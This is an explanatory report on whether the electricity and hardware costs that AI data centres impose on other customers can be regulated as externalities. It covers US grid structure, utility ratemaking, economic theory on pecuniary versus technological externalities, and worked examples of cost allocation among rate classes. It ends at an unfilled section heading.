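# Can the electricity and hardware costs of AI data centres be regulated as externalities?

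## How electricity reaches a data centre and how it is paid for

An AI data centre is a building or campus full of servers on which companies train and run artificial-intelligence models. These sites need a great deal of electricity and specialised hardware, which their owners buy from markets and networks shared with other customers. This can raise other people's costs in two ways. Electricity bills rise if a utility spreads the cost of new power plants and lines over all its customers, or if the extra demand raises the price of power itself. Phones, computers and electrical equipment become more expensive if AI buyers take a large part of a limited supply. An externality is roughly a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. Whether either effect counts as an externality, and what a regulator could do about it, depends a good deal on how customers pay for electricity. This section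 describes the American system first because most of the construction is in the United States.

### How much electricity data centres use

US data centres of every kind used an estimated 192 terawatt-hours (192 billion kilowatt-hours) in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026). *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) puts the share at about 4.5% for the same year, with consumption more than double that of five years earlier. AI work accounts for 15 to 25% of data-centre electricity, and its share is rising quickly, according to the Electric Power Research Institute's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026).

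EPRI projects that data centres will use between 9 and 17% of US electricity by 2030, depending on how many announced projects developers finish. In the low case, most sites now under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning are running by then. In the high case, all the sites in both groups are running, along with 30% of the projects in early planning. Smith and colleagues use forecasts of chip and server shipments to estimate a share of 11.8%, within a range of 9.5 to 15.3%.

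Agreement between two such different methods makes their results somewhat more credible, but companies can cancel both chip orders and building plans. IDC, the market-research firm that supplies much of the shipment data, has cut its forecast of AI chips shipped in 2030 by as much as half since the laboratory's previous report, partly because it changed the unit in which it counts them. *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026) cites a May 2026 forecast by Goldman Sachs that only 50 to 60% of the capacity due in the next year or two would arrive on time. This uncertainty matters for bills because a utility has to start building years before a data centre opens, based on a forecast.

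Demand is also very unevenly spread. Data centres already take more than a quarter of Virginia's electricity, and EPRI thinks the share could reach 41 to 59% by 2030. A single new site can need 100 to 1,000 megawatts, as much as 80,000 to 800,000 homes use. That comparison implies an average draw of 1.25 kilowatts per home. A single server packed with AI chips easily exceeds that, and a "hyperscale" data centre holds at least 5,000 servers and often many more. The largest site that the research group Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 megawatts of computing equipment in 2028, compared with an average draw of about 800 megawatts for the city of San Diego.

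### Energy and peak demand

The two figures are not exactly comparable, because San Diego's 800 megawatts is an average over the year, while Fairwater's 2,263 megawatts is the most its computing equipment could draw.

A kilowatt (kW) measures how fast a customer is drawing electricity. A kilowatt-hour (kWh) measures the amount drawn over time. A 2 kW heater left on for three hours uses 6 kWh. A megawatt is 1,000 kW and a gigawatt is a million. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts in every hour of the year uses 876 million kWh, and so does a factory that draws 200 megawatts for only half the hours. But if the factory is running when the whole system is under most strain, it needs twice as much power plant and wire capacity as the data centre.

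The American grid has spare capacity for most hours of the year. Lawson and colleagues explain that planners size it for the few hours of highest demand, typically on the hottest summer afternoons and the coldest winter nights. Fuel costs therefore depend on how many kilowatt-hours customers use, while the cost of plants and lines depends mostly on peak demand in kilowatts. A data centre that runs steadily uses equipment efficiently over the year, since little of it stands idle, but it also adds its full draw to peak demand unless it can cut back.

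Converting annual electricity consumption into grid connection capacity requires an assumption about how much of their capacity customers use. Smith and colleagues expect data centres to consume 649 terawatt-hours in 2030 in their central case, an average of about 74 gigawatts over the year's 8,760 hours. Sites currently use about half the connection capacity they request because they keep some spare for maintenance and breakdowns. At that rate, the forecast corresponds to about 148 gigawatts of grid connections. If utilities build for 148 gigawatts when something closer to 74 would have been enough, they will have bought equipment that nobody needs.

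### From the power plant to the customer

Power plants generate electricity, the high-voltage transmission network (above roughly 100 kilovolts) carries it over long distances, and the low-voltage distribution network delivers it to homes and most businesses. Very large customers can bypass the distribution network. The Congressional Research Service's *Electricity* notes that some heavy industry takes its power directly from the transmission network. A data centre of several hundred megawatts is a customer on that scale.

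Most data centres buy electricity from the local utility and get the same mix of power over the same lines as everybody else. Some also sign a contract with a particular power plant, but the plant still delivers to the grid and the data centre still draws from the grid. Others build a plant on or beside the site. According to figures that Lawson and colleagues cite, about a quarter of planned data-centre capacity is meant to use on-site power, though only 2.2% of the announced on-site power was operating in mid-2026.

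Ownership of the three parts differs from state to state. In the early 1900s the states gave electric utilities monopoly franchises. Only one company could sell electricity in a territory, and in return it had to serve everyone there at rates that a state regulator approved. Most of these companies owned everything from the power plant to the meter, and in many states they still do. Such a company, called a vertically integrated utility, forecasts demand, builds or buys what it thinks it needs, and asks the state's public utility commission for permission to recover the cost. Costs that the commission judges prudent go into rates, so customers bear much of the long-term risk of a bad investment. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (Beer, Chan and colleagues, 2026) makes this point, even though the Data Center Coalition, an industry body, paid for the work.

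Congress opened generation to competition with laws in 1978 and 1992, and much of the country then moved to a second model, in which independent companies own the power plants and sell into a wholesale market run by a regional grid operator. Load-serving entities, the companies that supply final customers, buy power in this market. The wires remain a regulated monopoly because building duplicate lines on the same street would be wasteful. The largest grid operator, PJM, serves more than 65 million people in all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C.

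In the wholesale market, the operator ranks power plants' offers from cheapest to most expensive and accepts as many as it needs to meet demand. All the accepted plants receive the price of the last offer accepted. When demand rises, the operator has to call on a more expensive plant, and every buyer pays the new price, including those whose demand has not changed. Some regions, including PJM, also hold a capacity auction, which pays plants to be available at future peaks.

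Investors in these regions bear more of the loss if a power plant turns out to be unnecessary. Customers feel a shortage sooner, because the market price rises without anyone having to build anything or get a commission's approval. The two models overlap in places, since a vertically integrated utility may also trade in an organised market. Some utilities belong to local governments or, in the case of cooperatives, to their members, and these mostly answer to their owners rather than to a state commission.

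### State and federal regulators

The Federal Power Act of 1935 gave the federal government authority over "the transmission of electric energy in interstate commerce" and over wholesale sales between states, which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) now exercises. The states remain mostly responsible for setting retail rates, choosing power plants, siting facilities and ensuring enough capacity. FERC's authority over rates does not extend to most of Texas, where the grid does not exchange power with its neighbours in the ordinary way.

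A data centre that buys from its local utility comes under two regulators. The state commission approves the price the utility charges it. The federal regulator, FERC, approves the rules of the market in which the utility may have bought the power, and the rates for the long-distance lines that carried it. Utilities generally pass those transmission rates on to customers in retail bills, so a state commission that wants to protect households has much less control over them than over local distribution charges.

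### What a utility may collect

For everything that a commission regulates directly, the starting point is the revenue requirement, the total that a utility may collect from its customers in a year. The training manual of the state commissioners' association, NARUC's *Ratemaking Fundamentals and Principles*, gives a formula which amounts to this:

Revenue requirement = operating expenses + depreciation + taxes + (allowed rate of return × rate base)

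Operating expenses include maintenance and administration. Depreciation recovers the price of equipment over its working life. The rate base is what the utility originally paid for the plant in service, less the depreciation already taken, with some adjustments. The allowed rate of return pays the lenders and shareholders who financed that plant. Utilities and customer groups dispute it in almost every rate case because the utility's profit comes from it. The commission authorises a return but does not guarantee it. Utilities usually charge customers for purchased power at cost, with no return added.

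A hypothetical utility has a rate base of $10 billion, an allowed return of 7%, operating expenses of $1.5 billion, depreciation of $400 million and taxes of $200 million. It is allowed to collect $2.8 billion a year, so if it sells 20 billion kWh, the average price is 14 cents per kWh. If it then spends $1 billion on lines and substations that last 40 years, the return adds $70 million and depreciation adds $25 million in the first full year. This raises the revenue requirement by $95 million, before any extra tax or maintenance. The utility collects a slowly shrinking charge for this investment every year for 40 years. The effect on the price per kWh depends on how much more electricity the utility sells over that period.

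Several rules about what enters the rate base directly affect data centres. If a customer pays for equipment outright, the utility normally leaves it out of the rate base, and other customers owe no return on it. Some regulators let a utility include plant that is still under construction, so customers begin paying before it runs. Recoverable plant should in general be "used and useful", which gives customers limited protection against paying for equipment built for a data centre that never comes. Jamison, in a University of Florida guide to rate-of-return regulation, treats it as unfair for a regulator to set prices too low to recover the past cost of older assets. That gives a commission that approved a substation in good faith a reason to let the utility keep recovering its cost after the customer leaves.

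Commissions typically revise rates every few years in a formal proceeding called a rate case. Between cases, a utility can recover certain costs through surcharges, but its main rates may reflect a customer base that has since changed a great deal.

### Rate classes and the household bill

Once the commission has fixed the total, it divides that amount among rate classes, which are groups of customers who pay under one set of prices, usually residential, commercial and industrial. NARUC compares this to slicing a pie, because if one class pays a smaller share of the fixed total, the others have to pay more. Depending on the state, a data centre may count as a commercial or an industrial customer, and some utilities now have a separate class for very large ones.

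In 2025 households paid an average of 17.30 cents per kWh, commercial customers 13.41 and industrial customers 8.62, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Factors affecting electricity prices*. Industrial customers take power in bulk and at higher voltages, which costs less to deliver, so the gap does not prove that they are subsidised.

Households and larger customers also pay different kinds of charges. A customer charge is a flat monthly sum for metering and billing. An energy charge is a price per kWh. A demand charge is a price per kW, usually applied to the customer's highest draw over any 15, 30 or 60 minutes in the billing period. Households typically pay only the customer and energy charges, so they pay most of their share of the cost of plants and lines through the price per kWh. Larger customers generally pay all three.

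A household electricity bill often has two main charges, supply and delivery, as National Grid's *Where does electricity come from?* describes. These charges cover several costs, and data centres can affect each one differently.

| Part of the bill | Who decides it | How data centres can raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Energy (supply) | Wholesale market under FERC's rules, or the state commission for a vertically integrated utility | Higher demand brings dearer plants into use |
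| Capacity to meet the peak (supply) | A capacity auction where the region has one; elsewhere mainly the state commission, through the rate base | Higher auction prices, or new power plants in the rate base |
| Transmission (delivery) | Largely FERC, with the cost passed into retail rates | Additions to the shared high-voltage network |
| Distribution (delivery) | State commission | Local equipment that a departing customer has not paid off; dearer transformers |
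| Taxes and public programmes | Legislatures and state commissions | Little direct effect |

Generation is the largest part of the electricity price on the national average. In PJM's territory, the capacity charge has recently risen most visibly. Rhodium Group, a research firm, found that high capacity prices began to enter supply contracts in June 2025 and pushed up prices in the Mid-Atlantic states. A customer of a vertically integrated utility outside a capacity market would not face this increase, but might instead pay for a new gas plant added to the rate base a few years later.

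### Competition for hardware

Data centres also compete with phone and laptop makers for memory chips, with utilities for transformers, and with other buyers for gas turbines. Turbines are in demand partly because developers who plan their own power plants prefer gas by a wide margin. Some of this competition raises electricity bills, because a utility that pays more for a transformer adds the higher price to its rate base. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group (2026) list high equipment costs among the factors that made recent increases in grid spending worse for customers, although general inflation in materials and labour has also contributed. The rest of the competition raises the prices of computers and phones, over which utility commissions have no authority.

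## When a price rise counts as an externality

If a new data centre raises a family's electricity bill, the family is worse off because of a decision in which it had no say. Economists use the word "externality" more narrowly than everyday speech, which may apply it to any such increase. For economists, it depends on how the data centre raised the bill, because some ways of raising it waste resources while others only move money from one person to another.

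### Harm through the air and harm through prices

The idea of an externality goes back to the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou. His book *The Economics of Welfare* describes cases where someone providing a paid service also harms other people, who have no practical way to get compensation. For example, smoke from factory chimneys dirties washing and damages buildings, and rabbits from a game estate overrun the neighbour's land. Because the factory owner does not pay for the laundry, the factory costs its owner less than it costs society, and it produces too much. Pigou proposed taxing such activities and subsidising those that benefit people who cannot be charged.

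In the same chapter, Pigou came to the opposite conclusion about losses caused by price changes. Some British towns that owned gasworks had delayed electric lighting because it would reduce the value of their gas plant. Pigou called this reasoning a "somewhat specious fallacy", since whatever the old producers lose when a price falls, their customers gain. The same argument applies when data centres push prices up, except that the buyers lose and the sellers gain.

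Pigou had earlier made a version of this mistake when he argued for taxing any industry whose costs rise as it grows, because each extra purchase raises the price for everyone else. Liebowitz and Margolis, in an article on network externalities, describe how Allyn Young and Frank Knight persuaded other economists that the extra spending was mostly a transfer from buyers to producers.

The terms "technological" and "pecuniary" come from Jacob Viner's 1931 article on cost curves. An effect is technological if one party's activity directly changes what another can produce or enjoy, as smoke does. It is pecuniary if it works only through prices, as when a growing industry bids up the price of its raw materials. Gehrke (2019), in *Three outstanding NOeG presentations*, traces the article to a September 1930 lecture in Vienna and describes the article as the model for countless textbooks.

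The distinction has never been perfectly clear. Scitovsky (1954), in *Two Concepts of External Economies*, accepted that pecuniary effects do no harm in a competitive market in equilibrium, but thought they mattered a great deal for investment. Investors can learn little from today's prices about what prices will be once other people's projects open, so two investors whose projects would both be profitable if both went ahead may each wait for the other. Investors in power plants and data centres are in roughly this position. Scitovsky called external economies one of the most elusive concepts in the literature, and Lagueux, in *Learning from the debate on externalities*, thought this was still true forty years later.

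### A worked example

Suppose customers in a competitive wholesale market buy 1,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity in one hour at $40 per MWh. Every additional 10 MWh requires a power plant that costs $1 more per MWh to run than the last. Existing customers cut their use by 2 MWh for every $1 increase in the price. A data centre then opens and buys 120 MWh, which is worth $80 per MWh to its owner.

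The price settles at $50. Existing customers now buy 980 MWh, the data centre buys 120, and the plants produce 1,100.

| Who | Gain or loss in the hour | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Existing customers | –$9,900 | $10 more on each of 980 MWh, plus $100 of lost benefit from the 20 MWh they give up |
| Power plant owners | +$10,500 | $10 more on each of the original 1,000 MWh, plus $500 profit on the extra 100 |
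| Data centre | +$3,600 | 120 MWh worth $80 each, bought at $50 |
| Everyone together | +$4,200 | |

The customers' loss and the plant owners' gain nearly cancel out. The data centre pays $6,000, which more than covers the $4,500 cost of running the additional plants plus the $900 value of the electricity that other customers would otherwise have used. The last megawatt-hour costs $50 to produce, and the data centre pays $50 for it, so it has no reason to buy power that it values at less than the cost of supply.

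Now suppose a regulator charges the data centre for its effect on the price. The first megawatt-hour it buys raises the price by about 8 cents, which costs existing customers $83 in total. With that $83 added to the $40 price, the data centre would have to pay $123 for power that is worth $80 to it, so it buys nothing. Existing customers are $9,900 better off than if it had connected, but the plant owners are $10,500 worse off and the data centre loses its $3,600 gain, so the group as a whole is $4,200 poorer. Liebowitz and Margolis say a charge like this "merely mimics monopsony power". A monopsony is a single buyer, or a group acting as one, that limits its purchases to force down the price.

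Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, objected to asking only how to restrain the party that does the damage, because protecting one side always hurts the other. In the example, keeping the data centre out would protect the existing customers at the expense of the data centre's owner and the power plants' owners. Coase argued that if everybody could bargain freely, they would reach the arrangement worth most to them in total, whoever held the legal right at the start. The existing customers would offer up to $9,900 to keep the data centre away, but its owner and the plant owners would want at least $14,100 to agree, so it would still connect.

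Millions of electricity customers cannot bargain with a developer. *Understanding The Problem of Social Cost* notes that economists focused more on the opening pages of Coase's 44-page article than on the later ones, where bargaining is costly and the choice of legal rule matters. For a pure price effect, the cost of bargaining changes who ends up with the money, but it does not make the data centre's arrival a waste of resources, because costless bargaining would have allowed it anyway.

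### What the result assumes

The first welfare theorem generalises this reasoning. If markets are competitive and none are missing, nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. These conditions are demanding, and electricity markets meet some of them poorly.

The price has to include every real cost of supply. If the additional plants burn gas and nobody pays for the pollution, the $50 is too low. The externality is then the pollution, and the obvious remedy is to charge every plant for its pollution. A data centre that makes blackouts more likely for its neighbours also imposes a technological cost on them, unless it pays for the reserves that would prevent the added risk.

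This has to hold further up the supply chain too. Liebowitz and Margolis give the example of shoes becoming more expensive because leather does. If leather costs more because good tanneries are scarce, the extra money shoe buyers pay goes to the tanneries' owners and there is nothing to correct. If it costs more because tanneries interfere with each other's production, the leather market has a real externality, but a tax on shoes would be a clumsy way to correct it. Higher prices for transformers and memory chips need to be traced to their causes in the same way.

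The example also assumes that sellers compete. A company that owns enough power plants can keep one of them out of the market and earn more on the rest, which is easier when demand is close to the limit of supply. New demand then does more harm than in the example, because the price rises above the cost of production and customers give up electricity that would have been worth supplying. But the new buyer is already paying too much, so a further charge on it would be the wrong remedy. Regulators normally act against the seller's conduct instead. A similar issue arises with memory chips, which only a small number of companies make.

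Finally, people have to be able to insure or borrow against the change in price. Lee and Zeckhauser (1982) address this problem in *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete*, whose title states their conclusion. A contingent claim is a contract that pays out if a particular event occurs, and no household can buy one that pays when a data centre opens nearby.

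*Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets* (Greenwald and Stiglitz, 1986) made the point much more general. It showed that when information is imperfect or some markets are missing, there is almost always some tax that could make people better off without making anybody worse off, even if the government cannot fix the underlying gaps. This result seriously undermines the idea that price effects never matter, but it is of limited help to an electricity regulator. Every real market has such gaps, so the theorem applies to bread and rented flats as much as to data centres, and somebody still has to work out which tax would help and how large it should be.

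Lee and Schmalz (2026) apply this line of theory to data centres in *Data Centers and Electricity Bills*. In their model, households can borrow only up to a fraction of the value of their assets, such as a house. Below that limit, a rise in the electricity price does no lasting harm, because households borrow to pay the bill and the utility's extra revenue later comes back to them. Once they reach the limit, they have to cut other spending. This lowers the price of their assets, which reduces the amount they can borrow, so they cut spending again. No single household considers its own part in this spiral. If moving were cheap, people could escape to a town without data centres, but they would have to pay for the move just when they cannot borrow.

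The remedy in the model is a rebate paid while bills are high. Its minimum size depends on how much of the bill a household can cover:

Share of electricity revenue to rebate = 1 – (cash and available credit left after normal spending ÷ electricity bill)

If a household can pay only $2,400 of a $3,000 bill, the rebate has to cover at least 20% of the bill, and a larger price shock would require a higher percentage.

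This result warrants caution. Lee and Schmalz do not model a data centre separately, but represent one as an increase in households' own demand for electricity, with supply fixed and all the utility's revenue eventually returning to households. They also do not estimate the size of the effect. The increases they mention, $16 to $18 a month in parts of Maryland and Ohio, seem too small to affect house prices much. The first step of the argument is easier to believe. A family with no savings and no credit has to go without something else to pay even a small increase, which hurts it more than losing the same sum would hurt a power company's shareholders.

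### Prices set at average cost

The example's most important assumption is that the buyer pays what the last unit costs to supply. That is roughly true in a wholesale market but often not for retail electricity. An article in the policy journal American Affairs points out that state commissions base rates on a utility's average cost, including equipment it bought long ago, rather than the cost of serving the next customer.

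Suppose a utility charges a data centre 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, but the new plant and lines needed to serve it cost 9 cents for each kilowatt-hour it uses. If the data centre draws a steady 100 megawatts, it underpays by about $17.5 million a year. The utility is entitled to recover its prudent costs, so at the next rate case the commission spreads the shortfall over all the utility's customers.

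For those customers this looks like any other price rise. But in the wholesale example, most of their loss became profit for the owners of existing power plants, whereas here it pays for fuel, steel and labour that the economy could have used elsewhere. The data centre gains because it pays less for its power than the power costs to supply.

This gives the data centre a reason to use electricity for work worth only 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, which leaves society a cent worse off for each kilowatt-hour. It may also choose a site where connection is expensive, or decide against cutting its use at peak times, because others pay most of the extra cost. In *The Answer to the Data Center Wars is "Get the Prices Right"*, the economist Craig Pirrong (2026) adds that developers will build too few power plants of their own if the grid is artificially cheap.

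Pigou's description fits this case fairly well. One party buys a service from another, and third parties bear part of the cost and cannot claim it back. Pigou's example of two roads, one of them narrow and prone to congestion, is an even closer parallel. Drivers crowd on to the narrow road because none of them pays for the delay they cause to the others. Knight replied in *Some Fallacies in the Interpretation of Social Cost* (1924) that a private owner would charge a toll for the narrow road, and that the most profitable toll would also be the one that stopped overcrowding. A grid with rates set at average cost is a bit like the narrow road without a toll.

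Some economists would still prefer to call this a subsidy or a badly set price, since it comes from regulation and a commission could end it by changing the rate. Their objection to the word "externality" is reasonable, but the name matters little because the buyer's private cost is still below the social cost, which leads it to make worse decisions. Of all the ways a data centre can raise other people's electricity bills, this comes closest to a true externality.

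The waste may be smaller than the shortfall. AI companies spend far more on chips than on electricity, so many of them would probably have paid the 9 cents. If so, the data centre would have used nearly as much power anyway, and most of the $17.5 million is a transfer from the utility's other customers to the data centre.

Electricity prices can also be too high. As EPRI reports, Borenstein and Bushnell (2022) found that American retail prices typically exceed the social cost of supplying one more unit, mainly because they also recover the fixed cost of plants and wires. A data centre that fits into spare capacity may therefore pay more than it costs to serve and help to cover everyone's fixed costs. In NRDC's *AI Should Pull Its Own (Electric) Weight*, the test is whether the data centre pays more than the utility spends to serve it. A report for the California State Assembly reaches a similar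 conclusion but also counts long-term costs. This matters because a site that fits into spare capacity this year may force the utility to build more in five years.

Utilities do not always have a strong reason to charge data centres the full cost of serving them. In *Extracting Profits from the Public*, Martin and Peskoe (2025) describe utilities competing for the business of large technology companies, and argue that they can fund discounts by moving costs on to the public. Unlike a shop that sells below cost, a utility may be able to recover the loss from customers who cannot go elsewhere.

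### Fairness

Whether a price rise is fair is a separate question. In the worked example the market worked properly, and existing customers still lost $9,900 to the owners of power plants. An economist who adds up gains and losses treats a dollar as worth the same to a pensioner and a shareholder, but a commission does not have to.

When prices rise, the transfer from buyers to sellers can be large compared with the waste. HEC Paris' *AI Data Centers Amplify Grid and Energy Price Risks* (2026) describes a study of planned American data centres in which losses outside the sector stay below 0.1% of GDP, even if nobody builds new generating capacity. But two-thirds of those losses fall in Texas, Virginia and the Carolinas, where wholesale prices could rise by 20 to 40%. A small national loss alongside a large regional price rise is consistent with much of the extra money going to power sellers.

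Poorer households also tend to spend a larger share of their income on electricity. Borenstein notes that recovering fixed and other non-marginal costs through electricity rates is far more regressive than income tax, and more regressive than even sales tax. If a data centre left a shortfall and the utility recovered it through the price per kilowatt-hour, that would be regressive in the same way.

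American utility law treats fairness as a goal in its own right. The Federal Power Act requires rates to be "just and reasonable" and forbids undue preference between customers, and state laws use similar language. Legal Planet's *A Tariff on Data Centers Could Help Them Pay Their Fair Share* (2026) describes utilities across the country trying to attract data centres without unfairly shifting costs to other classes of customer. A commission can therefore object to the $17.5 million gift even if the data centre would have used the same amount of power at the full price.

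The usual test of fairness is cost causation, the principle that customers should pay the costs they cause. It works well for a substation that serves one site, but is much less clear for a market price. On the hottest afternoon of the year, an old air conditioner and a new data centre both help to bring the most expensive plant into use, and the price would fall if either switched off. Blaming the newcomer assumes that existing customers had a prior right to the old price. That assumption needs its own defence, even though people may well share it. Coase's point that harm is two-sided applies here too.

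### Should regulators act on price effects alone?

Nobody in this debate makes much of a case for charging data centres less than it costs to supply them. The disagreement is about how to treat increases in the market price that occur even when data centres pay that cost in full.

Economists who would not regulate the price rise can point out that the higher price is useful. Ferraro (2026), in *Pricing Scarcity*, treats rising wholesale prices as a sign of pressure on a system that has to match supply and demand from moment to moment. When the price is high, some customers use less, and investors can see that a new plant would be profitable. If the government holds the price down, the shortage lasts longer. It would also be hard to decide what else to regulate, since electric cars, heat pumps and new houses raise the price as well. Liebowitz and Margolis warn that treating such effects as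 externalities would make almost every market a candidate for a tax or a subsidy.

A charge may also fail to change behaviour. The economics blog Knowledge Problem, discussing a 1962 paper by Buchanan and Stubblebine, gives the example of a person who enjoys the neighbours' flowers. If paying the neighbours would not lead them to plant more, the payment would only transfer money. Likewise, a fee only transfers money if a data centre pays it without changing its size, location or hours of use. Such a fee may be a good way to fund household rebates, but it would not make the power system more efficient.

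The best case for acting starts from how slowly supply responds. If nobody can build a power plant for several years, a price signal is of little use to households, who meanwhile pay more for electricity from plants that would have run anyway. Households cannot insure against this, and some cannot borrow. In *Bidding Against Bezos*, the campaign group Food & Water Watch argues that special rates for data centres do not address the root cause of rising prices. This is correct for the wholesale market, where a data centre can pay all its own costs and still raise the price for everyone else, as the one in the worked example did.

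Pirrong would much rather let developers choose between building and buying power, but thinks politics makes accurate electricity prices unlikely. In that case, Pirrong accepts, requiring data centres to build their own generation might be the best option left.

The case for leaving prices alone is stronger where new supply can be added fairly quickly. Where it cannot, there is a good case for helping households, but it supports rebates and faster construction more clearly than a tax designed to keep the data centre out. A rebate can preserve the price signal if it does not rise with a household's electricity use.

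### Three questions to ask about each cost

For power lines, capacity charges and memory chips alike, it helps to ask first whether the buyer pays the cost it adds. If the buyer does not, there is a real distortion, and the natural remedy is to correct the price. That cost includes equipment the utility will have to build later and equipment it has already built for a customer who may leave.

If the buyer does pay in full and other people's prices still rise, the next question is who receives the extra money. It may be profit for the owners of existing power plants or chip factories, which a government might want to tax or share out, or it may pay for new equipment, leaving no windfall to redistribute. The same rise in the wholesale price can also benefit different people in different states. An independent power company keeps the additional profit, while a vertically integrated utility that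 sells spare power at a higher price may have to pass some of the gain on to its customers.

The third question is whether supply can respond. If new producers can enter within a year or two, the high price will probably bring them in and then fall. If they cannot, the reason matters, because a shortage of turbines or skilled workers takes time to fix whatever a regulator does, but governments and grid operators can speed up permits and grid connections.

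## How a new large customer changes other customers' rates

A new data centre adds to a utility's revenue requirement. How much of the added cost other customers pay depends mainly on how the commission divides the total among rate classes, a step that *Today’s ratemaking challenges for utility regulators* calls cost allocation.

### Cost-of-service studies

A utility divides the total using a cost-of-service study. It first sorts its costs by function into generation, transmission, distribution and customer service. It then classifies the costs in each function as demand-related (most of the cost of plants and lines), energy-related (mostly fuel) or customer-related (costs such as meters and billing, which grow with the number of accounts). Finally, it allocates each group of costs to the rate classes in proportion to a measure of their use, called an allocator.

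Classifying costs takes judgement. A wind farm burns no fuel, so all its costs could count as demand-related. But if the utility built it mainly to burn less gas, some of those costs could arguably count as energy-related.

A hypothetical utility recovers $1 billion a year on sales of 10 terawatt-hours (TWh), an average of 10 cents per kWh. Its demand peaks at 2,000 megawatts. It classifies $600 million of its costs as demand-related, $300 million as energy-related and $100 million as customer-related. It allocates the demand-related costs among customer classes by their shares of demand in the peak hour.

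| Class | Use at the peak | Annual use | Demand costs | Energy costs | Customer costs | Total | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Households | 1,000 MW | 4 TWh | $300m | $120m | $90m | $510m | 12.75¢ |
| Commercial | 650 MW | 3.5 TWh | $195m | $105m | $10m | $310m | 8.86¢ |
| Industrial | 350 MW | 2.5 TWh | $105m | $75m | under $1m | $180m | 7.20¢ |

Real studies use many more allocators. They usually spare customers on the high-voltage network most of the cost of local distribution, for example.

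The utility in the example uses a coincident-peak allocator, which divides costs by each class's demand in the single hour when the whole system's demand was highest. Other utilities average the peaks of four or twelve months, or use each class's own highest demand, whenever it occurred. The street-lighting class pays almost nothing if only a summer afternoon hour counts, and much more if winter evenings count too.

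Households in the example account for half of peak demand but only 40% of annual use. If the commission split the $600 million by annual use instead of peak demand, households would owe $60 million less, or 1.5 cents less per kWh, and businesses would owe $60 million more. Each group can find an expert to defend the method that suits it. Martin and Peskoe quote a pioneer of utility economics on the "notorious disagreements among the experts" over which method is most rational. Courts seldom overturn a commission's choice, and commissioners may have political reasons for making it. In ten states they are elected and may want to please households, while commissioners appointed by a governor may prefer to please large employers.

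The utility also knows its own costs much better than anyone else involved in a rate case. Martin and Peskoe describe a federal audit which found that FirstEnergy, a utility operating in several states, had labelled lobbying expenses tied to political corruption as ordinary costs, which put them into customers' rates. Routine rate cases had not caught this.

### What a data centre does to the average

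A data centre appeals to a utility mainly because it uses electricity steadily. Its load factor, which is its average draw divided by its highest draw, is typically 80 to 90%, compared with 30 to 40% for a household (Bertolacini, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond the Headlines*). A 100-megawatt data centre with a load factor of 85% uses about 0.745 TWh a year.

If one connects to the utility in the example, the new average price is:

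New average = ($1 billion + added cost) ÷ (10 TWh + 0.745 TWh)

If serving the data centre adds $60 million a year to the utility's costs, the average falls from 10 cents to about 9.87, but if it adds $100 million, the average rises to about 10.24. The break-even point is $74.5 million, which is the old average of 10 cents multiplied by the data centre's consumption.

The added cost is hard to predict and can fall on either side of that point. Bertolacini and colleagues, from the consulting firm E3, compared what a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre in Virginia would pay with what it would cost to serve. They assumed no spare capacity, so the utility had to build or buy everything the site needed. Under a new tariff that the utility Dominion wrote to protect other customers, the site would pay $836 million in present value over the life of the equipment, against a cost of $799 million,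 leaving $37 million towards the cost of the existing system. The result depends on what new power plants cost, and ranges from a surplus of $166 million with cheaper sources of power to a shortfall of $92 million with more expensive ones. The data-centre company CloudHQ paid for this work and reviewed it before publication, though the shortfall is unfavourable to the industry.

### How the average can fall while households pay more

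The average includes the data centre's own purchases, so it can fall without anyone else paying less. Suppose the $60 million is $36 million for capacity and $24 million for energy. The utility adds these sums to its existing costs and runs the same study again, with the data centre as a fourth class. The data centre's share comes to $52.8 million, so the other classes must pay the remaining $7.2 million.

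Serving the data centre costs about 8.05 cents per kWh, but it pays only about 7.08. Other customers cover the difference, so their average rises from 10 cents to 10.07, even though the system's average falls to 9.87. The shortfall doesn't come from a discount or an accounting error. New capacity costs $360,000 per megawatt a year and existing capacity costs $300,000, and under the study every class pays a blend of the two. Other customers break even only when serving the data centre costs no more than it pays, and the system average is a poor guide to whether that is the case.

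The choice of allocator can reverse the result. The data centre accounts for 4.8% of peak demand but 6.9% of annual use, because it runs day and night. If the commission allocates demand-related costs by annual use, the data centre owes $66.6 million, which is more than the $60 million in costs it adds, so everyone else pays less than before.

| Case | Cost added | Data centre pays | Change for all existing customers | Change for households |
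|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak allocator, data centre at full power | $60m | $52.8m | +$7.2m | +$3.5m |
| Annual-use allocator | $60m | $66.6m | –$6.6m | –$2.6m |
| Peak allocator, data centre cuts to 40 MW in the peak hour | $60m | $34.9m | +$25.1m | +$12.4m |
| The same cut, planned in advance | $38.4m | $34.5m | +$3.9m | +$1.8m |
| Utility builds the capacity, data centre never opens | $36m | nothing | +$36m | +$18m |

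Each change is measured against what customers would have paid under the same allocator without the data centre.

### Cutting use in the hour that counts

A customer that can roughly predict the regional peak can lower its share of costs by drawing less from the grid in that hour. Martin and Peskoe explain that many large customers pay demand charges based on their draw during the peak, and that some reduce that draw by running backup generators when they expect one. A small business would save too little to justify forecasting peaks or installing a generator.

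If the data centre in the example uses 40 megawatts instead of 100 in the peak hour, its bill falls by almost $18 million a year. The utility has already built the plant and lines for all 100 megawatts, so its costs hardly change, and other customers pay the difference.

If the utility knows about the same cut in advance, it can build for 40 megawatts instead of 100, which lowers the added cost to $38.4 million. The data centre saves about as much as before, and other customers pay $3.9 million extra instead of $25.1 million. Martin and Peskoe object that utilities are planning for data centres to draw full power from the grid at peak demand, so customers pay for a larger system than necessary. A commission that rewards data centres for cutting back should therefore make sure that the utility includes those cuts in its construction plans.

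### Allocators from an earlier era

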